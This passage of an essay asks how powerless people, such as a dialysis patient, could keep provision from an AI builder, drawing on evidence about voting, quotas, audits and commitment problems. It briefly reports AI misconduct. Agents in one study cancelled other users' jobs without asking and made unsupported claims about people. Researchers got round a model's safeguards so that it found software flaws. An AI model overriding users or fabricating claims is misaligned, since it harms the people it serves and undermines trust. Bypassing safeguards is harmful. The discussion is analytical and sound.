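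The records show only how much money each county received, so the comparison cannot trace it to individual Black families. Courts were also desegregating southern schools in those years, but Cascio and Washington got similar results when they accounted for desegregation and local activism. They also found that more Black teenagers stayed in school where the money had increased.

Brazil is perhaps the cleanest test, because nobody's legal rights changed. Illiterate Brazilians had regained the right to vote in 1985, but the paper ballot required voters to write down a candidate's name or five-digit number. In São Paulo in 1998, voters had to choose among 1,265 candidates for the state legislature alone. Nearly a quarter of Brazilian adults could not read or write a simple note, and officials discarded huge numbers of ballots as blank or invalid. In the 1990s the electoral authority, aiming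 to count votes faster, introduced a machine with a telephone keypad that displayed the candidate's photograph and warned voters about mistakes.

Fujiwara (2015), in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*, used a shortage of voting machines to study their effects. In 1998 most states used the machines only in municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters. The share of ballots that counted was more than ten percentage points higher in municipalities just over this threshold than in those just under it, and the difference was largest where many people were illiterate. By 2002 the whole country had the machines, so states with many large municipalities got most of their new voters in 1998, and the others got most of theirs four years later.

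Health spending followed the same pattern, rising first in one group of states and then in the other. Fujiwara estimates that a complete switch to the machines raised health care's share of a state's budget by 3.4 percentage points, or about a third. Among mothers who had not finished primary school, the share who saw a health professional at least seven times during pregnancy rose by seven percentage points, and the share of babies born underweight fell by half a percentage point, from an average of 7.7 per cent. There was no comparable change among better educated mothers, who were more likely to use private doctors.

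The comparison covers only 27 states. A statistical test that allows for this leaves the increase in prenatal visits uncertain, though the results for health spending and birthweight are more robust. It is still hard to think of another reason why one group of states would do better for four years and then the other, with both changes coming straight after an election.

### Who holds the office

In the simplest models of elections, it doesn't matter who the politicians are, because anyone who wants to win must offer what voters want. India has tested this by reserving political offices for particular groups. From the 1990s, a third of village councils had to be headed by women, and officials chose these councils by taking every third one from a numbered list, which was effectively random. Women could already vote in every village, but they rarely became head. In the West Bengal district studied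 in *Women as Policy Makers* (Chattopadhyay and Duflo 2004), they led only 6.5 per cent of the unreserved councils.

Chattopadhyay and Duflo surveyed 265 councils in a district of West Bengal and a poorer district of Rajasthan. They used villagers' complaints to find out what men and women wanted. In both districts, women, who fetched the water, complained about it more than men did. In West Bengal, women also complained more about roads, partly because road building gave them work. In Rajasthan, men complained more about roads, because they travelled to find jobs.

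| | Council reserved for a woman head | Other councils |
|---|---|---|
| Drinking water facilities built or repaired per village, West Bengal | 23.8 | 14.7 |
| Drinking water facilities built or repaired per village, Rajasthan | 7.3 | 4.7 |
| Share of villages with good roads, West Bengal | 41% | 23% |
| Share of villages with good roads, Rajasthan | 90% | 98% |

The opposite results for roads are the most persuasive part of the study. If women had simply been better or worse administrators than men, roads should have changed in the same direction in both places. The vote alone had evidently not got women the wells they wanted. However, the study covers only two districts, and complaints show what people ask for, which may differ from what they need.

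India also reserves seats in state legislatures for members of the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, two groups that have long suffered poverty and discrimination. Pande (2002), in *Can Mandated Political Representation Increase Policy Influence for Disadvantaged Minorities?*, examined 16 states from 1960 to 1992. A group's number of seats depends on its share of the population but changes only at an election that follows a new census. This delay let Pande separate the effect of having more legislators from the effect of having more voters. When the Scheduled Tribes' share of seats rose by one percentage point, so did the share of the state budget spent on welfare programmes for them. The same increase for the Scheduled Castes raised the proportion of government jobs reserved for disadvantaged groups by about half a point, but did not increase welfare spending on the castes.

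Total spending did not rise in either case. Education's share of the budget fell by nearly 0.4 percentage points for each additional percentage point of seats, so some of the gains may have come at the expense of other poor people, or even of the beneficiaries' own children. Reserved government jobs tend to go to the better educated members of a group. A patient too ill to work would gain little from a representative who won jobs for her caste.

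Later research has found smaller benefits for the Scheduled Castes. *From quotas to classrooms* (Owens, Upward and Vinod, 2026) reports that constituencies reserved for them developed no faster than others, even after legislators received funds to spend on local projects. Earlier work by Francesca Jensenius had found the same and suggested a reason. Only a member of the Scheduled Castes can stand in a reserved constituency, but everyone there votes, and most of the voters belong to other groups. The representative also needs a party to nominate her, so people outside her community can remove her.

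A national law seems to have made these representatives more useful. From 2010 India required private schools to set aside a quarter of their primary places for children from poor and minority families, but enforcement varied greatly. Owens and colleagues found that private school enrolment was higher in reserved constituencies, by 1.6 percentage points for all children and 0.8 points for Scheduled Caste children. *Do Party Politics Undermine Ethnic Quotas?*, a summary by the research network EGAP of a study of village-level caste and tribal quotas, suggests that the quotas probably do not reduce inequality for these groups, though the study covers only one election cycle.

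Evidence from Brazil is more favourable to women in office. Hessel, González Jaramillo and colleagues (2020), in *Increases In Women's Political Representation Associated With Reductions In Child Mortality*, followed 3,167 municipalities from 2000 to 2015. Deaths among children under five fell where a woman became mayor and where women won at least a fifth of the seats in the state legislature. Unlike in the Indian villages, the places with women in office were not chosen at random, and voters who elect women may also want better health care, which could itself have reduced deaths.

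### Whether democracies save more children

If people without votes are so badly neglected, we would expect countries to look after their poor much better once they become democracies. Ross looked for this improvement in the deaths of infants and young children, which are concentrated among the poor, and did not find it. In 44 countries that became democracies between 1970 and 1999, infant mortality fell by 10.7 per cent in the five years before the change and by 7.4 per cent in the five years after.

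Many earlier studies found that democracies did better. Ross argues that they left out the most successful dictatorships, which tend to publish less data. Among the authoritarian states he examined, those with little data cut child mortality by 47 per cent between 1970 and 2000, compared with 39 per cent for the rest. One prominent study excluded six rich oil states where infant mortality fell by 82 per cent. Once he included the missing countries and allowed for lasting national differences and worldwide progress in health, he found that democracy had little or no effect.

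Democracies spend more on health and education, but Ross suggests that the money goes largely to people on middle and high incomes, who switch from private clinics to public ones while the poor get no more care than before. That would fit the argument from incentives quite well, because politicians would be competing for voters in the middle, and the poorest would have votes but little influence.

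Ross's finding remains disputed. *Democracy, Dictatorship, and Infant Mortality Revisited* (2003) had reported that democracies had lower infant mortality at every level of development, and Fernando Martel García's 2014 replication of Ross reached the conclusion in its title, *Democracy is good for the poor*. In *Democracy Reduces Inequality*, Ho, Mabeu and Pongou (2026) compared births within families, using records of individual births in Africa from 1960 to 2016. They found that democratisation narrowed the gap in infant deaths between more and less vulnerable children, apparently by improving access to public health services. Comparing siblings controls for stable differences between families, but not for other changes in a country that coincided with democratisation.

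These results conflict less with Fujiwara's than they may seem to. A study that sorts countries into democracies and dictatorships would count Brazil as a democracy both before and after the voting machines, so it would miss the change that mattered to less educated mothers. Ross's work remains a strong challenge to the view that the powerful never serve people without votes. Infant mortality fell by almost half worldwide between 1970 and 2000, largely because cheap treatments spread, and many dictators allowed this. An AI system that made dialysis very cheap might help the patient in the same way, whoever controlled it.

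### Complaints, meetings and audits

Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson's *Power to the People* (2009) tested a more direct way than elections for residents to hold health workers to account. The experiment covered 50 rural clinics in Uganda, half of them chosen at random. Around the chosen clinics, local organisations gave residents a report card comparing their clinic's performance with others, and held meetings at which residents and staff agreed on improvements and on how residents would monitor them. The residents could not dismiss anyone or change the budget. A year later, these clinics were treating about 20 per cent more outpatients, and deaths among children under five were 33 per cent lower than in the comparison areas.

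That effect is larger than the one Miller found for women's suffrage, and it came from little more than a few meetings. But each group had only 25 clinics, so chance could have exaggerated it. Pia Raffler, Daniel Posner and Doug Parkerson later ran a very similar programme around 376 Ugandan clinics and surveyed more than 14,000 households. Treatment improved modestly and patients were somewhat more satisfied, but they did not use the clinics more, and child mortality did not fall. The researchers also found no evidence that residents' monitoring had caused the improvement in treatment.

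The larger trial deserves more weight. Ugandan health care had improved between the trials, which may have left less for residents to fix, so the original result could have been correct for its time and place. But a builder who wanted to avoid sharing power could not cite these trials as proof that a complaints meeting works just as well.

*Monitoring Corruption* (Benjamin Olken, 2007) compared monitoring by residents with government audits in an experiment across 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. In some villages, officials learned in advance that government auditors would certainly check the project, up from the usual chance of about 4 per cent. In others, residents received hundreds of invitations to the meetings at which officials accounted for their spending, and some also received anonymous comment forms. To measure theft, engineers dug into the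 finished roads and estimated what the materials should have cost.

Audits that were certain to happen reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, from roughly 28 per cent. The invitations brought more people to the meetings but made little difference to total missing spending. They reduced theft from wages, because each worker knew what he should have received and had a personal reason to complain. Nobody had a similar reason to check whether the road contained enough gravel. A dialysis patient would likewise have a personal reason to complain if her own session were cancelled, but no similar reason to check whether the system had bought cheaper filters for everyone.

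Audits had limits too, because officials in audited villages gave more of the jobs to their relatives, which auditors were less likely to catch. The audits also depended on other people's power. The auditors worked for a national government, officials feared prosecution, and the findings were due to be read out at a village meeting. Olken's result shows that the needy don't always have to do the checking themselves, but it gives no reason to expect honest inspection where nobody can punish the person inspected.

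### Votes and the conditions around them

Influence helped people in need most when it changed who could remove a politician or who ran the budget. In the studies of suffrage and reserved offices, these changes typically shifted a few per cent of a budget, and occasionally up to a third of a government's spending on a particular service. Inviting people to meetings had much less effect on average.

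The formal right to vote did little by itself to bring these results. Illiterate Brazilians had the right for more than a decade before voting machines gave them a ballot they could use. Indian women had it for decades while men decided where to dig wells. The groups whose votes did bring results had other advantages. American women had organisations that could tell politicians what they wanted. Black southerners often lived in the same districts and voted the same way, so a governor could please many of them by improving a few schools. All these groups were also large. The Brazilian machines effectively gave the vote to about a tenth of the electorate, whereas people who need dialysis are a tiny and scattered minority.

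Yet dialysis patients in the US won public health insurance even though they were a tiny share of voters. In 1972, when only about 10,000 Americans were on dialysis, Congress extended Medicare, the public insurance for older people, to nearly everyone with kidney failure. The year before, a patient named Shep Glazer had undergone dialysis in front of a congressional committee while he described what would happen to people who could not afford it.

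No politician needed the votes of 10,000 people spread over fifty states. Doctors and patients' groups had lobbied skilfully, and members of Congress seem to have been moved by patients whom an existing machine could keep alive. This is a serious counterexample to the claim that the powerful always neglect people who cannot reward or remove them, but a weaker one to the claim that they often do. Congress did not extend the same help to people with other fatal and expensive diseases, many of whom needed it just as urgently but could not show their need as dramatically.

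The patients also had advantages that someone under the builder's control might lack. They could speak freely, find allies among voters and appeal to legislators who had to defend their decisions in public. Anyone could develop kidney failure, so many healthy voters had some interest in the outcome. The builder could also fall ill, but she can pay for her own treatment.

### A builder with no election to lose

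In all of these elections, politicians wanted to stay in office and voters could vote them out. The builder holds no office, so vᵢ in the formula at the start is zero for everybody. Each person's treatment depends on how much the builder cares about them and on what else she would like to do with the money. Giving the patient a vote in a poll that the builder could ignore would not change this. The results from Alabama and Brazil would apply to the builder only if the vote could bind or remove her.

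Companies respond to people who can reward them, mostly customers and investors. If vᵢ stands for how much a person can spend, it is close to zero for the patient and very high for the builder's richest customer. Training can introduce a similar bias. If developers improve a system using ratings from its users, people who cannot afford it or are too ill to use it supply no ratings, and the system will tend to improve for others. Workers can sometimes press an employer by withholding their labour, but they have less leverage here because the system already does most of the work.

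The patient might instead influence the builder through an elected government that regulates the system. The evidence on voting then applies more directly, along with its limits. She would belong to a small group that politicians could safely overlook, and the effects of an AI system's objective are harder to see than a new well. An election also decides many issues at once, so few people would choose a candidate because of how a system allocates dialysis.

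Reserved places on a board that controls the system might help more, as they helped women in the Indian villages. But a village head had a full-time post and real influence over a budget, while one patient among twenty board members would have much less influence. If the builder chose the patient, or the other members could dismiss her, she would be in much the same position as the legislators from the Scheduled Castes who depend on other people's votes.

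A single AI system that serves very many people would make some checks easier, but it would remove other safeguards. Olken's auditors had to visit each village, while auditors with full access to one system could test how it treats patients everywhere. But people dissatisfied with one clinic in Uganda could at least compare it with the next, and researchers could learn that voting machines mattered because some Brazilian states got them before others. If everyone depends on the same system, the patient cannot switch to a different one, and nobody can see how she would have fared under it.

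An AI system might also lack the motives that worried James Mill, such as the desire for money or office. Its objective could give great weight to the patient's life whether or not she can do anything in return. The argument from incentives then applies to whoever can change that objective. If the builder can lower that weight when her care becomes expensive, the patient depends on the builder's motives, even if the system is impartial until then.

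## Whether provision can be guaranteed without a share of control

The builder could promise the patient never to lower that weight, and she might mean it. But if dialysis becomes expensive, the builder will gain by breaking her promise. The patient can see this in advance, which makes the promise hard to believe. Economists call this a commitment problem. If the builder could solve it, the patient would be sure of her treatment and would not need control as a safeguard.

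### Why elites shared the vote

In the nineteenth century, the rich men who ran several European countries gave poorer men the vote, although they could expect the new voters to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that the rich did this because they feared revolution and could not prevent it with promises of money. The poor could threaten revolt only occasionally, for example during a slump, and a government that made promises under that threat would have no reason to keep paying once it passed. The vote was more convincing because it let the poor set taxes themselves even after the threat had passed.

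Suppose that the poor need 10 units a year from the rich, and that a successful revolt would bring them only 4 a year because fighting destroys much of what they would win. In any given year, they can revolt with probability q. The rich pay 10 in those years and nothing in the others, so their promise to provide is worth an average of 10q a year. The poor will settle for it only if 10q is at least 4, so q must be at least 0.4. If they can revolt every other year, the promise is worth 5 and the rich can keep all the power. If they can revolt only one year in five, it is worth 2, and the rich have to grant the vote, which secures the poor 10 every year. Acemoglu and Robinson's own model also allows for people valuing early payments more than late ones, but it has a similar threshold.

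Frequent threats therefore, surprisingly, make it less likely that the vote will be extended. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, built a welfare state before its workers had real political power, while Britain and France extended the vote. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) cites Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, who introduced social insurance in the 1880s while banning the socialist party he was trying to win workers away from.

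The rich will also pay no more than they have to. If the poor can revolt every other year, the rich can keep the peace by paying 8 units in each year of threat, because that averages 4 units a year. The poor then live on less than half of what they need. Their income depends on how much damage they can do, so it would be the same if they needed 20 units.

If q is zero, the poor can never revolt, and nothing forces the rich to pay them or to share power. Concern for their reputation might make the rich more likely to keep their promises when threats are rare. Acemoglu and Robinson show that if each side can respond to how the other behaved in the past, promises can keep the peace at somewhat lower values of q. Below a certain value of q, though, only giving the poor the vote can keep the peace.

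The history fits this account fairly well. Britain extended the vote in 1832 after two decades of riots, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, said he aimed "to prevent the necessity of revolution". According to *Crisis without Collapse*, Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen found that extensions of the vote across Europe between 1820 and 1938 tended to coincide with signs of revolutionary threat. But the 1832 reform left out 23 million people, including nearly all the poor, and in Acemoglu and Robinson's basic model a reform that leaves the poor in a minority achieves nothing. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that one could add a middle class to the model. The University of Exeter's *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy* describes another objection, that governments at the time had no tax system capable of moving large sums from rich to poor, so the rich could not have made the payments in the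 model even if they had wanted to. Fear of revolt was probably one important cause among several. The commitment problem doesn't depend on this history, since anyone who will later gain by breaking a promise faces it.

The builder faces a commitment problem too. She might agree to share control if she could trust the patient and the teacher to leave her rich, but once they had a majority, they would gain by taking everything. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), explaining the Nobel prize that Acemoglu and Robinson shared with Simon Johnson, notes that harmful institutions often persist because of such problems.

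### If nobody needs the workers

*The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays from 2025, argues that AI could leave most people with no leverage. On its account, governments and companies look after ordinary people because people earn them money and can affect their hold on power. A government builds schools because educated workers pay more tax. If AI does the work, schooling no longer raises tax revenue, even if parents would still prefer human teachers.

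The essays compare this with the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their citizens because the government's money comes from those resources. They predict a stronger effect from AI, which doesn't run out and could replace soldiers and officials too. They suggest tracking the share of government revenue that comes from corporate taxes, which was 11.5 per cent in the average OECD country in 2022. A large rise would suggest that governments were coming to depend on AI companies instead of workers.

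*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose their influence without anyone intending it. People steer governments and markets deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but they also influence them by being needed. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, officials can ignore a cruel rule, and a government that ruins its taxpayers loses its revenue. If organisations replace people with AI one job at a time, because it is cheaper and faster, this influence disappears. An automated police force might also predict a protest and stop it before it began. In the example above, q would fall towards zero, and so would the 4 units that a revolt could bring.

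Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people stay comfortable, perhaps on a basic income, but have less and less effect on what the economy produces or the government does. In the absolute case, they struggle to get necessities, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The patient would still get her dialysis in the relative case, so an instrumentalist would object only if he expected things to get worse. Pettit would object even if they didn't, because she would be living under other people's unchecked power.

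The patient is an awkward case for this argument because she may already be too ill to work. Rich countries spend a lot on people who will never work again, and the United States has paid for nearly everyone's dialysis since the 1970s. Governments must have a reason for this other than a return on investment. Defenders of the argument can answer that sick people have votes and working relatives, and that healthy workers support public health care because they may need it one day. If so, she would lose her protection when her allies lost theirs. But some of those allies also help because they care about her, and automation gives them no reason to stop caring.

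*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that technical progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. People who are losing their jobs can still vote, and many can still strike, so they might interrupt that progress before they lose the power to do so.

### Oil states, abundance and the ballot

Norway's government gets about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil and looks after its people extremely well. Its public fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian. *The Intelligence Curse* accepts the example but points out that Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil. It cites a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway is good evidence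 that a democracy can share out a windfall that its citizens did little to produce. But Norway still needs its citizens as soldiers, nurses, officials and taxpayers, so its example doesn't show how a government would behave if it didn't need them for anything.

Two dictatorships with similar wealth are closer to the patient's situation. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose comparison *The Intelligence Curse* quotes, attribute such differences to how much each ruler feared for his survival. *The Intelligence Curse* adds that a ruler who builds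 clinics out of fear can close them later, and that one with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones would have less to fear.

Yet Oman's sultan, who had defeated the main rebellion against him by 1976, kept the clinics open and went on expanding public services for decades. He may have feared another revolt or wanted Omanis to think well of him. The comparison therefore supports both sides. People without power can do very well under a ruler who chooses to help them, but in these two countries a child's chance of survival depended heavily on who ruled.

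Abundance might make such help much easier to find. Suppose the builder will spend only a ten-thousandth of her budget on the patient, whose dialysis costs $100,000 a year. If the budget is $10 million, the patient gets $1,000, which is useless to her. If AI raises the budget to $1 billion, she gets all the dialysis she needs, although the builder cares no more than before. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, accepts that AI could bring superabundance and great freedom, but focuses on the less likely outcome in which it concentrates the economy and breaks democratic institutions.

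*The Intelligence Curse* replies that neither greed nor rivalry between states has a natural stopping point, so a rich builder may still feel that she has nothing to spare. Dialysis also uses a lot of clean water and electricity, so its cost could rise if AI companies wanted the same resources. These replies weaken the argument from abundance without refuting it, because someone who cares a little is easier to find than someone who cares a lot. The argument fails only if the builder doesn't care at all, or wants to punish the patient for something the patient said, because the builder would then spend nothing on dialysis, however large her budget.

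The simplest objection is that most people in democracies already have the vote, and if they keep it, they don't need to threaten a revolt to win it. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses the legal status of AI agents, responds to fears of disempowerment by saying that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

But something has to stop a government from taking the vote away. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can withdraw it, arguing that people are difficult to exclude once they have formed parties. They also report that France gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848 and took it away from 2.8 million of them in 1850. A government that does this needs officials to strike names off the register and soldiers to face the crowds. If machines did both jobs, the change that made revolt impossible would also make it easier to take the vote away.

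A government could also keep elections but influence what voters think. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models an elite that needs majority approval and can pay to change people's opinions. As AI makes persuasion cheaper, a single ruling elite has reason to divide the public more quickly, though competition between elites can have the opposite effect. Kulveit and colleagues write that elected politicians may also come to rely on AI systems to draft, interpret and carry out laws, so that people still vote but their votes have less effect.

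The objection from voting seems strong for the next few years, because people have votes and governments still need their work. This is also a reason for people in need to seek guarantees now. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on the use of AI models and argues that governments should adopt it before they lose the incentive.

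### Nineteen days without a model

In June 2026 many people discovered that they could lose an AI system overnight. Anthropic released two models on 9 June, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cybersecurity partners. On 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company could not reliably check nationality right away, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

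The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) judged that it probably rested on a 2018 export law and called its breadth unprecedented. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and the model had identified software flaws for them. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws, but it also trained a new filter that blocked the method in more than 99 per cent of cases. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

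People outside the United States had benefited from the models without having any control over them. They could not vote for the government that issued the order, and they had no right to a hearing. Americans could vote, but they lost access too, because no election was due in those two weeks. Even Anthropic could not keep its promises to its customers. If the patient lived abroad and the builder's system ran on American servers, the builder could keep a sincere promise of dialysis only if the American government allowed it.

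Users of Fable 5 could switch to another model for nineteen days, but people who need dialysis often die within two weeks of stopping it. The government may still have been right to act quickly on a security risk, and Anthropic itself thinks governments should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process. For an essential service, that process could require notice, a quick appeal and an exemption that keeps treatment going in the meantime. The appeal would give a foreign patient a small share of control, though she still couldn't vote in American elections.

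### Guarantees and who can end them

A guarantee should be hard to end, but somebody must be able to correct it when it goes wrong. Arranging both is difficult because anyone who can change a guarantee for good reasons can usually change it for bad ones.

| Guarantee | Who could end it | Who could correct its mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Legal right to treatment | A legislature, or whoever can amend the constitution | Courts and legislators, if the patient can sue or complain |
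| Public fund that pays an income | The government that owns it | The patient, in what she buys; the government, in how much it pays |
| Trust | A court, or a government that seizes the assets | Trustees, and a court if they fail |
| Personal share of computing power | Whoever can switch off the machines | The patient, within her own share |
| Fixed AI objective | Nobody, if it is truly fixed | Nobody |
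| Veto for the poor | Whoever can abolish the veto | Representatives, who can block a bad change but not make a good one |

Legal rights can last a long time. The health insurance that Bismarck introduced in 1883 survives in a modified form, after two world wars and several changes of constitution. *Crisis without Collapse* counts constitutional rights to social support, along with the vote, among the ways elites make their promises believable. Such rights suit a patient who is too weak to campaign, because once her treatment stops she can go to court instead of having to win an election. But a right is more than a promise only if someone can sue to enforce it, and suing lets her start a process that can overturn the builder's decision. The right therefore already gives her the kind of control that an appeal provides.

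A public fund could instead give her an income to spend on treatment. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare such a basic income with "universal basic capital", under which everyone owns a share of the economy's machines and lives on the proceeds. They expect that if AI could do all essential work, chips, robots and other physical capital would become the scarce resource and earn almost all income. Taxes on AI software would then raise less and less revenue, while taxes on physical capital would raise more.

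A basic income also has to rise with the economy if people are to keep their share of it, and Growiec and colleagues suspect that the owners of capital would lobby for slower increases. Shares in capital grow without further political decisions. But it matters less to the patient whether her income keeps up with the builder's than whether it keeps up with the price of dialysis. An income tied to the cost of what people need would protect her better than one tied to average wealth, provided nobody could manipulate the measure of cost.

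Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, sees control as the main difference between such schemes. A basic income leaves citizens with little control of the capital beyond their vote, whereas shares could let them decide how to use it. But Growiec and colleagues warn that capital shares will not keep inequality down for long if people can sell them or accumulate other people's. A patient who could not afford this month's treatment might sell her shares to pay for it, giving up a lifetime's income. Preventing the sale would protect that income but reduce her control over what she owns.

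Several separate guarantees are safer than one. *Automation and Political Power*, a forum post, suggests that unrelated funds and trusts under different managers might help preserve people's power after automation. Suppose a trust that could pay for the patient's dialysis has a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year. Its chance of failing within thirty years is about 45 per cent. If she has two such trusts and they fail independently, the chance that both fail in that time is about 21 per cent. Real trusts are seldom so independent. The same government could seize both, and if both had invested in the builder's company, they might collapse together.

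### A share of the machines for everyone

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest sharing the gains from automation by taxing AI services and paying rebates to the public. They have also proposed giving people shares of computing power, the capacity of the chips that run AI. The patient could use her share to run her own AI agent to manage her care, or rent it out to pay for dialysis. She would have both an income and something other people wanted, which would restore a little of the leverage that workers might lose.

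Equal shares do not reflect differences in need, however. The healthy teacher would get as much computing power as the patient but would have no dialysis to pay for, so the patient would need a larger share or some other help. The chips would also be in an operator's data centre, and a right to use a machine is little help when someone else can order the operator to turn it off, as Anthropic's customers learned in June.

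Personal agents can also interfere with one another. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared teams in which each user had a separate AI agent with a single agent that served everybody. They tested up to five leading models in 77 scenarios where users shared something scarce, such as a computing budget or a group booking. On average, the single agent did better in each of the study's four settings. In one test, researchers' agents shared a budget too small for all their jobs. Teams whose agents ran on Claude Opus 5 achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, against 64 per cent for a single agent. As teams grew, more agents did nothing, and agents running on some other models cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without asking.

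One setting was a clinic where every appointment was taken and patients with urgent problems called during the morning. To fit one in, an agent had to move a routine appointment and rebook the person who lost it. When the facts about a patient's condition arrived over several calls, the Opus 5 teams succeeded 70 per cent of the time and the single agent 85 per cent. With GPT-5.6-sol, the teams succeeded 57 per cent of the time and the single agent 93 per cent. Missing information was only part of the problem, because in 80 per cent of the cases where the Opus 5 teams failed to get such a patient an appointment, at least one agent had all the facts by the end.

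Clear rules removed the problem when Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to insist on a same-day visit for urgent patients, to act on information that came through other callers, and to book before ending the call. With these rules, the Opus 5 teams succeeded 95 per cent of the time across all the clinic scenarios, compared with 84 per cent for the single agent without them. Adding an agent to lead the team also helped in the test with the shared budget.

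These results count against the idea that the patient would be safe if everyone had their own agent. They offer less support for putting the builder in charge of a single system. The single agent in the experiments was trying to serve all the users, and its only difficulty was doing that well. The experiments didn't test an agent whose owner wanted to spend the clinic's money on something else. And if patients' agents work best under common rules, somebody has to write the rule that urgent cases come first. No patient can make that decision about the shared system through her own agent.

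### Locking the objective

Perhaps the builder could make that rule permanent by giving the patient's needs great weight in her system's objective and then destroying her own means of changing it. This would solve the commitment problem completely, since she could no longer break her promise and no patient would need a vote, a lawyer or an ally to hold her to it.

An objective that nobody could change would also make any mistake in it permanent. If it guaranteed dialysis, it might keep patients on the machine long after doctors had learned to grow new kidneys. Guaranteeing "whatever treatment she needs" would avoid this, but the system would decide what those words meant, and nobody could overrule it. Developers do not treat their own instructions as final. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution, the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave, and in October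 OpenAI reorganised its equivalent, the Model Spec. Neither company needed its users' permission. The companies can therefore correct errors, but for the same reason neither document could guarantee the patient anything.

Even a perfect document would not ensure that an AI always behaves well, because alignment is still unreliable. Anthropic wrote in June that probably no developer can yet make a model that users cannot trick out of its safeguards. In one of Paliskara and colleagues' settings, agents running on Opus 5 worked as personal assistants, arranging meals and trips. They made unsupported claims about people in 58 per cent of the team runs, as judged by Opus 5 itself. It would be reckless to give up the power to correct a system that might make such claims when handling medical records.

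A veto could allow corrections while preventing betrayal. In *Machiavellian Democracy* (2011), the political theorist John McCormick proposed a similar veto for the United States, based on the tribunes of ancient Rome, who could block measures that harmed ordinary citizens. His tribunate would consist of 51 people chosen by lottery, excluding the wealthiest tenth of households. During their single year in office, they could veto one law, one executive order and one Supreme Court decision, and call a referendum.

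A similar body could guard the objective of the builder's system. Its veto would not help the patient if the system had never paid for dialysis, because a veto only blocks changes. Once she had the treatment, though, the veto would be valuable, especially if the tribunes could block cuts to people's care but not improvements. This is a much smaller share of control than a vote on everything the system does, and the builder could still run the rest. But the tribunes might not protect the patient. A lottery among the poorer nine-tenths of the population might choose nobody who had ever needed dialysis, and a rich builder could try to bribe the winners or wait for a more agreeable group next year.

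The builder might also ignore the tribunes. An ordinary veto works because officials, and in the end the police, refuse to carry out what the tribunes have blocked. Engineers could make this veto depend less on other people's obedience by designing the system to accept no new objective without the tribunes' digital keys. But the builder could still train a second system without the lock and move her money and clinics to it, and then the patient would need a court or a government strong enough to stop her.
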